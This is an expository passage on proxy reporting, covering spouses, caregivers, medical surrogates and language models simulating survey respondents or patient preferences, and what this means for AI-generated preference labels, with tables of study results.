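The researchers also expected that prompting both partners to think about the same kind of information would bring their answers closer. Before a question about how often someone arrived late for work, some people listed circumstances that could cause lateness, and others said what type of person they or their partner was. The prompts did not reliably help. Without a prompt, the partners' reports of lateness correlated at .93, but when both had thought about circumstances, the correlation was −.06. For newspaper reading, every combination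 of prompts gave lower agreement than no prompt. This is probably because the same prompt brought different things to mind for each partner. Developers who add a list of considerations to a labeling prompt similarly assume that it will bring the model's labels closer to human judgments, and they should check whether it does.

A proxy with no clear impression of someone's behavior can base an estimate on the answer options in the questionnaire. Schwarz and Bienias (1990) asked students about weekly television viewing and gave them a list of either low or high amounts to choose from. Respondents tend to assume that the middle of a list represents the average person, so ten hours looks modest on the high list. The table gives the share of answers above ten hours a week. Its last two rows come from the couples survey, in which Schwarz and Wellens repeated the experiment.

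| Person described | High list | Low list | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself (students) | 44% | 12% | 32 |
| A close friend | 51% | 14% | 37 |
| A "typical undergraduate" | 71% | 13% | 58 |
| Oneself (couples survey) | 54.5% | 30.5% | 24 |
| One's partner | 60.1% | 34.2% | 25.9 |

The list had its largest effect on answers about a typical undergraduate, someone the respondents did not know. When people answered about a partner they lived with, the effect was hardly larger than when they answered about themselves, and a parallel question about taking out the trash also showed no significant difference between self and proxy answers. Answering for someone else seems to make people more suggestible only when they know little about that person. An AI label for "the typical user" is closer to the undergraduate case than to the partner case. But a rating scale may not influence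 a model in the same way, because models do not always respond to question wording as people do.

### Using oneself as a guide

Proxies can also draw on their own taste. Projection means using one's own preference to predict someone else's, as when a man who likes a new coffee maker assumes that his wife will like it too. When Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) asked husbands and wives to predict each other's preferences for new products, the spouses started largely from their own preferences and then adjusted. Hoch (1987) found that many people would have predicted others' answers more accurately if they had relied more on their own, despite projection's reputation as a failure to consider the other person.

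A little arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose that husbands' and wives' ratings of a product have the same average and the same variance, s², and that they correlate at r. A wife who wants to predict her husband's rating could do one of three things:

- Guess the average rating. Her expected squared error is s².
- Give her own rating. Her expected squared error is 2(1 − r)s².
- Start at the average and move a fraction r of the way toward her own rating. Her expected squared error is (1 − r²)s².

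The third method, partial projection, is the best of these whenever r is strictly between 0 and 1. Pure projection beats guessing the average only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.3, the error is s² for guessing the average, 1.4s² for pure projection and 0.91s² for partial projection. But guessing the average and partial projection both require her to know the average. If she has no idea what people in general think of the product, her own reaction may be the best evidence she has. What she knows about her husband can improve the prediction further, but only if it is correct, and the party ratings suggest that a confident impression of a spouse is often too simple.

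Similarly, a model's tendency to favor text like its own causes little error in its preference labels when users like the same kind of text, but a lot when they don't.

### Language models as survey respondents

Since 2023, researchers and market research firms have asked language models to answer surveys as a described person or group would. A prompt might describe a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who has a job and 14 years of education, and ask how worried she is about climate change. The model is a simulated respondent that answers from the proxy-person perspective, like the people who rated the health of hypothetical patients from short descriptions. Some firms build "digital twins" from detailed data on real people and sell the twins' answers as a cheap substitute for interviews.

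Whether a model can report other people's attitudes and behaviors depends heavily on what a researcher needs, and the results are most favorable for whole populations. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models on a survey of social attitudes in the United States and a survey of values in 63 countries. In one version, the model saw a person's demographic details and chose a single answer. In the other, it gave a probability for every answer option.

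The researchers then compared the overall distribution of answers with the human distribution, using a measure that equals 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they are completely different. On the US survey, the single answers scored 0.056 to 0.090, and the probabilities scored 0.011 to 0.023, very close to the human distribution. The values survey showed the same pattern with larger errors. This supports asking for percentages, as in the rent control specification, instead of collecting one choice from each of many simulated people.

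*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,482 people in Chile. Accuracy was above 0.90 on questions about trust in institutions, but results were much weaker on some other questions. Accuracy this high is easier to reach when people mostly agree. Two consultancies funded the work. Earlier work cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reported that models predicted the effects of changes in survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

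Other tests went worse. A September 2026 Pew Research Center report by Smith and colleagues, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 US Senate races, synthetic survey data missed the actual margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this result serves its interests, but the votes are public and the gap is not enormous.

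### Choosing respondents by their answers

Most simulated surveys try to match each simulated person to a kind of real person. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, gave this up. They looked for any set of simulated respondents whose combined answers, with suitable weights, reproduce those of the public, even if no individual respondent resembles anyone. Their method has two stages:

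1. A model writes up to 300 profiles from a bank of attributes such as ideology, values and habits of thought. The procedure measures how much the answers vary and writes more profiles of the kinds that produce disagreement. It also writes extra profiles for questions on which nearly all the simulated respondents agree.
2. A regression assigns weights to the profiles so that their combined answers match the real percentages on 85 percent of the survey's questions. It gives most profiles a weight of zero. The researchers use the remaining 15 percent of questions as a test.

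Across 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey, the mean squared error on the test questions was 0.014. The error was 0.025 for a baseline in which the model invented varied people for the survey's topic, and 0.029 for profiles based on US census data. The square roots of the first two errors show that the typical miss in the share of people choosing an answer was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the baseline. Each survey cost around 80 cents to simulate.

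The baseline went through the same regression, so the improvement over it comes from the greater variety of the profiles. But the regression accounts for much of the accuracy. On the one wave where Wang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, the error rose from 0.0087 to 0.0332, or from about 9 points to 18. So the method works well when a developer already has human answers to most of a survey and wants to estimate the rest. Because it corrects simulated answers with human data, its accuracy is little reason to trust simulated answers that haven't been calibrated.

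Another test shows how much variety matters. Profiles written for the United States, reweighted to fit answers from Hong Kong, predicted Hong Kong opinion better overall than profiles written for Hong Kong did. But the Hong Kong profiles were more often the more accurate ones on questions where the two populations differed most, which are the questions where a developer would most want a local answer.

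### Predicting one person

The good results for populations mostly do not hold for individuals. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table predicted 58.9 percent of answers correctly. The best model tied with it, and the smallest model was about nine points worse. On the values survey, the table predicted about 39 percent correctly, and the models scored 11 to 22 points lower. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the overall pattern. A developer with even a modest amount of human data would therefore have done at least as well without a language model.

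These models received only demographic details, but a much fuller description helps less than one might hope. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each prompt contained 31 facts about the participant, including country, age, household income and health, and 21 answers about personal values, such as the importance of caring for nature or following traditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered.

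The models' answers correlated with the real person's answers at 0.28 and 0.26. They correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer for someone with that profile, which the researchers estimated from the human data. Real people's answers correlated with this typical answer at 0.44, so the simulated respondents were more typical of their profile than the real people were.

The most common answer for a profile is also the best guess for each person who has it, so giving that answer every time isn't necessarily a mistake. But if someone treats a thousand of these guesses as the answers of a thousand people, those people will wrongly appear to be unanimous.

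### Lost variety and excess consistency

Simulated respondents usually disagree with one another less than people do. *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) gave five models descriptions of families that more than 11,000 people in China and the United States had rated for how ideal they were. The models agreed with people about what improves a family, such as better communication and higher income. But the models' ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and the models put too much weight on harmony and respect. Anyone relying on them would have overestimated how much people in both countries agree about family life.

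Asking a model the same questions again doesn't restore the variety found in people's answers. When Suchecki and Florès ran GPT-5-mini three times on the same profiles, its answers varied between runs only 12 percent as much as people's answers vary around what their profiles predict.

Suchecki and Florès's results closely parallel the Mannheim finding about party ratings. They measured the effective number of independent dimensions in the 15 answers, which would be 15 if no two questions were correlated and 1 if a single trait determined every answer. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These figures imply that a typical pair of questions correlated at about 0.20 in people and about 0.37 in the models. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so the consistency came from interpreting the same profile in the same way each time, not from matching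 earlier answers.

Other teams found similar results in 2026. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites two examples. Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated across questions. Moon and colleagues found that neither descriptions nor extra training on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

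Models also use a profile much as a proxy uses a general impression. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people. The fact closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. For a question about climate change, that might be how much the person cares for nature. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. But someone who cares deeply for nature may still worry little about the climate, for reasons no profile mentions.

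The resemblance may have different causes. A wife simplifies her husband's politics partly because she has not heard all his thoughts. A model may give uniform answers because of its training. Some evidence suggests that RLHF makes a model's output less varied, but Suchecki and Florès did not test whether RLHF explains their results. The warning about consistency still applies to models, because adding more facts to a description may make a model's answers more predictable without making them more like the person's.

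### Differences between groups

A proxy who relies on impressions may also rely on stereotypes. To measure this in models, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers depends on which group people belong to:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

A value of 0 means that group membership does not help predict the answer, and 1 means that it determines the answer. Political views accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among Americans, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5 percent for humans and about 67 percent for the highest model. The models exaggerated group differences for most combinations of question and group, and the more capable models did so at least as strongly as the smallest one.

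Such errors can change decisions, for example when a company wants to know which group cares most about privacy. Chen and colleagues found that the models inflated the gaps between groups two to four times. The models also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US cases and in most of the cross-cultural ones. Pew also reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

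Models can also err in the opposite direction. In the study of ideal families, Peng and colleagues found that the models understated differences between groups and missed a difference between men's and women's ratings. Perhaps models exaggerate a difference when the description and the question are plainly related, as with political identity and gender roles, and miss it when the link is less obvious. Nobody has tested this properly, and the two studies used different models and questions. For now, a developer who wants labels from a particular group's perspective has to check that group's answers, because the size and direction of the error can't safely be assumed.

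*Probable but Not Valid* cites a study in which models did not show people's usual response biases, including the tendency to agree with whatever a question states. The models also reacted to wording changes that made no difference to people.

### Predicting what users will do

Surveys mostly collect opinions, but developers also want to know how people will behave when they use an AI system, especially when they will rely on its answers. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw questions on subjects such as mathematics and law, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They had to decide whether to use the hidden answer or look it up themselves.

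Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models playing the user the same 90 questions as people. Like people, the best model, Mistral Small, relied more on confident answers than on hesitant ones. But people relied on confident answers 87 percent of the time and on hesitant ones 9 percent, compared with 43 and 11 percent for Mistral Small. Across all conditions, its rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. A developer using it would have badly underestimated how readily people trust an AI that sounds confident.

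The researchers also asked whether models could at least predict how reliance changes from one subject to another. Mistral Small's error on these differences was 8.3 points, worse than the 4.6 points from assuming that the subject makes no difference. A second group of 50 people would be expected to differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

The human data come from one small study. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, well short of the strongest models of 2026, so stronger models may do better. The effect of adding personas is harder to dismiss. When Wang and Hu gave a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, varied user descriptions, its average error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2, so a developer who checked only the overall rate would have thought the simulation had improved.

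## Reporting other people's health and treatment choices

Many of the people health surveys most need to describe are too ill or confused to answer questions. In the major surveys of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, proxies supply 10 to 30 percent of responses. Health researchers have compared proxies' answers with people's own, question by question. They have also tested whether relatives can predict which treatment a patient would choose, which is closer to what a model does when it labels one of two responses as better.

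### Errors by type of question

Health research that questions both members of a couple about the same person leaves out everyone who is unable to answer. Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, therefore compared different but similar people. They used a survey of Medicare beneficiaries living at home between 2006 and 2011. They estimated the probability that each person would have a proxy, known as a propensity score, from the person's age, education, income, diagnoses and other records. They then matched each proxy report with a self-report from someone with nearly the same score, which gave 7,780 pairs.

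The table shows how many people had a problem according to each kind of report. The relative risk is the proxy figure divided by the self-report figure, so 1 means no difference.

| Problem | Self-reports | Proxy reports | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.01 |
| Feeling depressed | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.03 |
| Social activities | 44.8% | 53.8% | 1.20 |
| Memory loss | 18.1% | 35.5% | 1.96 |
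| Bathing or showering | 13.6% | 31.6% | 2.32 |
| Making decisions | 13.8% | 39.3% | 2.85 |
| Eating | 3.5% | 10.8% | 3.10 |
| Managing money | 14.1% | 54.1% | 3.83 |

Proxies reported more problems than people reported for themselves on almost every question, except those about the senses, where the answers were nearly the same. Relative risk can be high even when the difference in percentage points is small. Few people have trouble eating, so a difference of 7 points triples the rate, while the difference for managing money is 40 points.

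Li and colleagues concluded that researchers can accept proxies' answers to observable or easy questions but should be cautious about private or complex ones. Their figures only partly fit this rule. The gaps are large for managing money and making decisions, which are complex. But the gap is also large for needing help in the shower, which anyone in the household can see, and it is tiny for depression, which is private.

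Imperfect matching may explain some of this. The records show whether a person has dementia but not how severe it is, and someone with severe dementia is more likely to need both a proxy and help with washing and money. Before matching, the relative risk for managing money was 8.24, so recorded differences between the two groups accounted for much of the original gap. Unrecorded differences could account for some of the rest.

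The small gap for depression has a different weakness. Suppose 66 of 100 people feel depressed and their proxies also pick out 66, but 20 of those do not feel depressed. The proxies must then have missed 20 people who do, so 40 of the 100 reports would be wrong even though the two rates are identical. A study cannot detect such errors if its self-reports and proxy reports are about different people.

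Studies that compare patients' answers with those of their own caregivers can detect disagreements about individual patients. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* (Zini and Banfi, 2021) reports that Lapin and colleagues found higher agreement on physical function, sleep and the effects of pain than on cognition, anxiety and depression. This supports the rule about observable questions better than the Medicare figures do. It also suggests that proxies can overstate physical problems in general and still know which patients have more of them, while their reports of depression can be right on average but wrong about many individuals.

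A developer who checks AI labels would want to know which of these errors they contain, because a constant bias is easier to correct than a failure to tell cases apart. Even a bias may not apply to every proxy. In Lapin's study, caregivers on average rated the patients' health worse than the patients did, but 16 to 24 percent rated it better. Correcting every caregiver's report by the average gap would make the reports from that 16 to 24 percent less accurate.

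### A similar pattern in China

Li's results might apply only to people who are old or disabled. *Assessing the proxy response bias of EQ–5D-3 L in general population* (Liang, Che and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of matching to 44,134 people aged 15 and over in Shaanxi province, China. Proxies answered for about a fifth of them. The questionnaire, EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

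After matching, proxies reported more problems on all five questions. Liang and colleagues measured the gap as an odds ratio, where the odds are the share of people with a problem divided by the share without one.

| Question | Self-reports | Proxy reports | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 3.7% | 7.6% | 2.13 |
| Usual activities | 5.9% | 10.2% | 1.79 |
| Mobility | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.52 |
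| Anxiety or depression | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.35 |
| Pain or discomfort | 12.9% | 14.1% | 1.11 |

As in the Medicare study, the average gap was larger for physical tasks than for feelings. But the overall effect was small. On a 0-to-100 scale, proxies rated people's health less than one point lower than similar people rated their own.

A researcher who used only the unmatched figures would have got the direction of the error wrong. Before matching, proxies reported pain less often than people who answered for themselves (13.3 against 14.6 percent) and gave slightly higher overall ratings. Both differences reversed once the researchers compared similar people. The people proxies described were younger and had fewer illnesses, and 14 percent were students, compared with 2 percent of those who answered for themselves. Many were probably just out when the interviewer called.

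Neither study shows that the proxies were wrong. A man may say that he dresses without difficulty, while his daughter, who does up his buttons every morning, says that he can't manage. A nurse could find out who is right by watching him dress. A preference label often can't be checked from outside in this way, because the user's own choice is the standard.

### When proxies report too little

In earlier surveys cited by Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau (2004) in *Perceptions of Disability*, proxies sometimes reported more problems than the people they described and sometimes fewer. The people proxies answer for usually differ from those who answer for themselves, so the researchers ran an experiment to avoid this problem. In 1,002 US households, interviewers telephoned one randomly selected adult aged 40 or over and asked whether that person and one other adult in the household had a disability.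 About two weeks later they called again, questioning the same adult in a random half of the households and the other adult in the rest.

In the first round, 16.2 percent of people said they had a disability, and proxies reported one for 15.8 percent. In the second round, the figures were 17.1 percent for self-reports and 12.0 percent for proxies, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The researchers suspect that some people in the first round volunteered when the interviewer asked for the adult with the most recent birthday, which would have made the selection less random and the second round more trustworthy. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and a difference that appears in only one of two rounds is modest evidence.

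Proxies could overreport or underreport disability because people disagree about what it is. The paper describes a man who uses a wheelchair but does not consider himself disabled, since his home and workplace suit him well, though his neighbors might consider him disabled. It also describes a woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder is controlled with medication. She may consider herself disabled, although others see her coping well at work and at home. A proxy relying on visible evidence would overreport disability in the first case and underreport it in the second.

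The repeated interviews also show how consistent the answers were. When the same proxy answered twice, the two answers conflicted in 5.7 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent when people answered twice about themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. When the respondent changed between rounds, the answers conflicted in 11.8 percent of cases, so people and their proxies probably based their answers on different information. Husbands and wives gave more consistent reports than other proxies, but nobody checked whether their reports were more accurate.

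### A false jump in body weight

Proxies' errors can distort a measured national trend. The National Health Interview Survey, a large US household survey, stopped accepting proxy answers about adults in 1997. That year, average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) rose unusually fast. Reither and Utz (2009), in *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey*, traced most of the jump to this change.

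Reither and Utz combined data on about 1.7 million adults from 1976 to 2002. Proxies described about 31 percent of the people surveyed before 1997. On average, they reported the same heights as people who described themselves, but lower weights. With age, education and similar factors held constant, the gap was about 1 pound for non-Black men, 3 pounds for Black men, 5 pounds for non-Black women and 7 pounds for Black women. When Reither and Utz plotted only the self-reports, BMI rose smoothly through 1997. This is good evidence against other explanations, such as the survey's switch from paper forms to laptops that year.

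Simple arithmetic shows how the jump could arise. In 1996 the average BMI was 26.0 in self-reports and 25.3 in proxy reports. If proxies describe 31 percent of people and put their BMI 0.7 too low, ending proxy reports raises the national average by about 0.2 without anyone gaining weight. Similarly, a developer who replaces human labels with AI labels between two versions of a chatbot could mistake the change of labeler for a change in users' taste, for example if the new labels favor longer responses.

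Body weight also shows why researchers should be careful about calling a trait observable. A husband sees his wife every day, but he doesn't see the number on the scale, and she may not tell him. Adult height hardly changes, so a proxy who learned it once can report it for years. The gap in weight was small in the late 1970s and grew as Americans became heavier, so a correction based on the early data would have been too small by the 1990s.

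Reither and Utz estimated the gap separately for different groups and added it to the weights proxies reported. If proxies' answers for women of a certain age and education were 5 pounds lower than self-reports, for example, the procedure would add 5 pounds. This removed most of the jump, but the corrected figures were still lower than those from another national survey, in which staff weighed and measured people. Self-reports are also too low, and the correction could only raise the proxies' answers to that level. For the same reason, adjusting AI labels to match those from a pool of contractors reproduces whatever errors the contractors make about users.

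### Predicting treatment choices

When a patient can no longer make medical decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. In the United States, surrogates are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which means taking the proxy-person perspective, sometimes when the patient's life depends on the decision.

To find out how well surrogates do this, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still make decisions and ask which treatments they would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the answers. For example, researchers might ask whether the person would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to recover.

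*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a review that combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than relatives the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were even less accurate in several studies.

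Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that uses no knowledge of the individual. They knew from opinion polls that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a small chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and that most refuse it otherwise. Their rule predicts that every patient wants treatment if that chance is at least 1 percent. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

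Relatives may still know something useful, since the rule and the surrogates may have been wrong about different patients. If so, combining their predictions would help. But the result does show that a high accuracy figure can mean little. In one of the polls, 75 percent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who predicted "no" for everybody would be right three times out of four but would misjudge every person who wanted treatment. The lookup table that matched or beat the language models in predicting survey answers succeeded in much the same way.

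### Confident partners

A more recent Swiss study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), analyzed the answers of 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had also taken part in the survey. Each person stated their own wishes for the end of life and then their partner's. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 percent answered for their partner exactly as the partner had.

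Respondents did best at predicting whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery were unlikely. On this question, 81.3 percent were right, 8.4 percent were wrong and the rest said they had no idea. Among those who gave an answer, about 91 percent were right. But 94.6 percent of the people surveyed said they would forgo treatment, so predicting this for every partner would have been right about 95 percent of the time. Knowing their partner seems to have led some respondents away from the most likely answer here.

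Respondents did worst at judging how important it was to their partner to choose where to die. The question had four possible answers, and even when the researchers counted "important" and "very important" as the same answer, 42 percent of respondents were wrong. About 30 percent were wrong about whether it mattered to their partner not to die alone, but only 7.5 percent were wrong about living without pain, which nearly everyone wants.

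More than 80 percent of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said "very well" answered 0.66 more of the 11 general questions correctly than those who said they did not know them well. But respondents got only 5.1 of the 11 exactly right on average, and confident partners were wrong about the preferred place of death in 42 percent of cases. True accuracy may be even lower, because some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together.

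Other comparisons also give little reason to trust proxies just because they are close to the patient. Zini and Banfi describe a study in which proxies who saw the patient every day agreed with the patient about physical function no better than those with less contact. In the Medicare data, the relative risk for managing money was 4.36 for spouses, 3.64 for other relatives and 4.14 for people outside the family. A close relationship helps if it means the proxy knows the particular fact in question, but many couples have never discussed where they would like to die.

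### Language models on the same task

Researchers have begun to give language models similar tests. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), used a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in a few listed features. The options were cancer treatments, and the features were expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used 28 of a patient's choices to predict 20 others and was right 70.5 percent of the time.

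It was right 53 percent of the time when given 5 earlier choices, barely better than chance, and 64 percent of the time when given 10. Further examples added little. It was more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously, as we would also expect of a person.

The 70.5 percent figure is close to the 68 percent that surrogates achieved, but the tasks were very different. Surrogates predicted decisions about resuscitation and breathing machines without a list of the patient's earlier choices, whereas GPT-4 had such a list and predicted trade-offs between survival and cost. The 50 patients in the GPT-4 study were also synthetic, with choices that the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. A real patient might refuse a treatment because of how a sister died, which is not one of the listed features.

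In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team tested more varied preferences. Cheng and colleagues generated 605 synthetic patients from a statistical model of real patients' choices between donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 predicted 75.5 percent of choices correctly after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, 78.2 percent after three and 80.0 percent after five. One choice reveals little about a person, so most of this accuracy probably came from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that lasts longer.

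Without knowing how random the synthetic patient's choices were, one can't tell whether GPT-4's 80 percent is close to the best possible accuracy or well below it. Models of this kind usually make choices partly random, using the same formula that turns a gap between two reward scores into a probability. If one kidney scores one point higher than the other, the synthetic patient picks it 73 percent of the time, so even a perfect model of the patient's preferences would predict the choice correctly only 73 percent of the time.

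GPT-4's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than the results for the Swiss couples might suggest. It averaged 75.6 out of 100 with one earlier choice and about 79 with three or five, so overall GPT-4 was neither too sure nor too doubtful. A developer who wants to send only the doubtful cases to people would also need to know whether GPT-4 was less confident on the choices it got wrong.

Models simpler than language models can also predict treatment choices. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes three that predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, one added the kind of data found in medical records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent accuracy. In the Swiss survey, 63.3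 percent of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar here, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been only about 7 points less accurate than the best model.

The smallest study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), reported the most striking figure. It had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them about their future medical care, and reported 86.7 percent agreement with the agent. If that means 13 of the 15 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 96 percent. Asking people whether they agree with an agent's answer is also an easier test than having the agent predict an answer they haven't revealed.

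### What hypothetical choices can support

All these tests use imagined illnesses, which is hard to avoid. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and it is too late to ask. If doctors withhold treatment, the patient may die, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness.

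The authors therefore recommend comparing predictors on the same imagined scenarios, with people who can still answer. Such a comparison can show that a model predicts stated choices better than relatives do, but not how often either would be right at an actual bedside, where the patient may be in pain and the relative under great stress. Tests on synthetic patients are a further step removed from real decisions, and adding more of these patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make them more like real patients.

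Chatbot developers are in a much better position than doctors because their users can usually answer for themselves. A developer can show some users two real responses and record which they choose, so there is little reason to rely on hypothetical choices or the choices of simulated users.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

Shalowitz and colleagues point out that even if a model predicted patients' choices better than their families do, this would not settle who should decide. Patients may care about which treatment they receive and also about having someone they love make the decision. Relatives may find deciding a comfort or a terrible burden, and the few studies on this did not give a clear answer.

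Some philosophers object that even a correct prediction fails to respect the patient if it is based on other people's preferences. In response, Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on what the patient has written or on other data about them. It would help surrogates decide and might relieve some of their stress. Other critics think this still fails to respect autonomy, which means making one's own choices and not just getting what one would have chosen. Coyne's authority role for human labels rests on a similar idea.

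*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a more practical objection to personalized predictors. If a patient's messages reveal what the patient wanted, the family can read them. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. The paper instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and context. This argument is a little too simple, because many remarks together can point toward a choice even if none of them settles it, and a model may be better than a tired relative at weighing them. But the search tool has a clear advantage, since it lets the family see the evidence and how old it is.

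A precise number can also make people less likely to look for evidence. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may mistake a system's confidence for moral authority, and that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. Funer and Hempeler (2026) worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract from helping people write down their wishes while they still can. Developers face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to spend money on a better AI labeler or on asking more users.

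### Expectations for preference labels

The health results suggest where a developer should look first for errors in AI labels. The table pairs some labeling questions with the health questions they most resemble. Its last column contains predictions, since models may not make the same errors as human proxies.

| Labeling question | Similar health question | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which response keeps to the word limit? | Height | Little divergence, because the answer is in the text |
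| Could this user follow the instructions without help? | Managing money | A tilt in one direction, perhaps toward underrating the user |
| Which message would comfort this person more? | Depression | A believable average that hides many errors about individuals |
| Which of two plans would this user choose? | Life-prolonging treatment | High accuracy that comes mostly from knowing what the majority wants |

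A question's wording does not always show how observable the answer is. "Is this explanation clear?" mentions only the text, but the answer also depends on what the reader already knows, much as a husband's report of his wife's weight depends on what she has told him. A developer can make such a question safer by splitting it in two, so that a model checks whether the explanation defines its technical terms and a sample of readers say whether they understood it.

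For the remaining private questions, more background on the user may not be enough. A model that has read a user's entire chat history may still lack the one relevant fact, as a spouse of forty years may. If the model gives a label of 0.95, the developer can compare that figure with how often users choose the response, and with how often a guess based on the majority would have been right.

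## Where AI labels depart from human preferences

Research on proxy respondents suggests that AI labels should be most accurate when the answer is visible in the text, and least accurate when it depends on someone's taste or on facts unavailable to the model. Researchers have now compared models' choices with people's in enough fields to check this. People often disagree about which response is better, so a model's rate of agreement with them means little unless we also know how often they agree with each other.

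In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between responses from 17 public datasets. On average, the models matched the dataset's label only 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But some of those labels came from people, some from other models and some from benchmark answer keys, so the average mixes very different tasks.

### Practical questions

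Everyday advice should be a favorable case for AI labels, since many people can judge it and the text contains nearly everything they need to do so. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on questions from two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026). For each forum, three volunteers read 60 pairs of responses and chose the one more helpful to the user, or called a tie. The agreement rates exclude ties.

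| | Engineering | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with each other, on average | 69.3% | 77.2% |
| Model with each volunteer | 78.0%, 72.5%, 61.7% | 75.0%, 80.0%, 61.8% |
| Model with volunteers, on average | 70.7% | 72.3% |

The paper concludes that the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a fair conclusion for engineering. On cooking, the model's average agreement rate was about five points below the volunteers', though its kappa was slightly higher (0.33 against 0.30). With 60 pairs, chance alone can move an agreement rate by about 12 points either way, so the sample is too small to show whether the model did worse than the volunteers.

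The volunteers needed no expertise and had not asked the questions themselves, so the result shows agreement between two kinds of proxy.

### Code style

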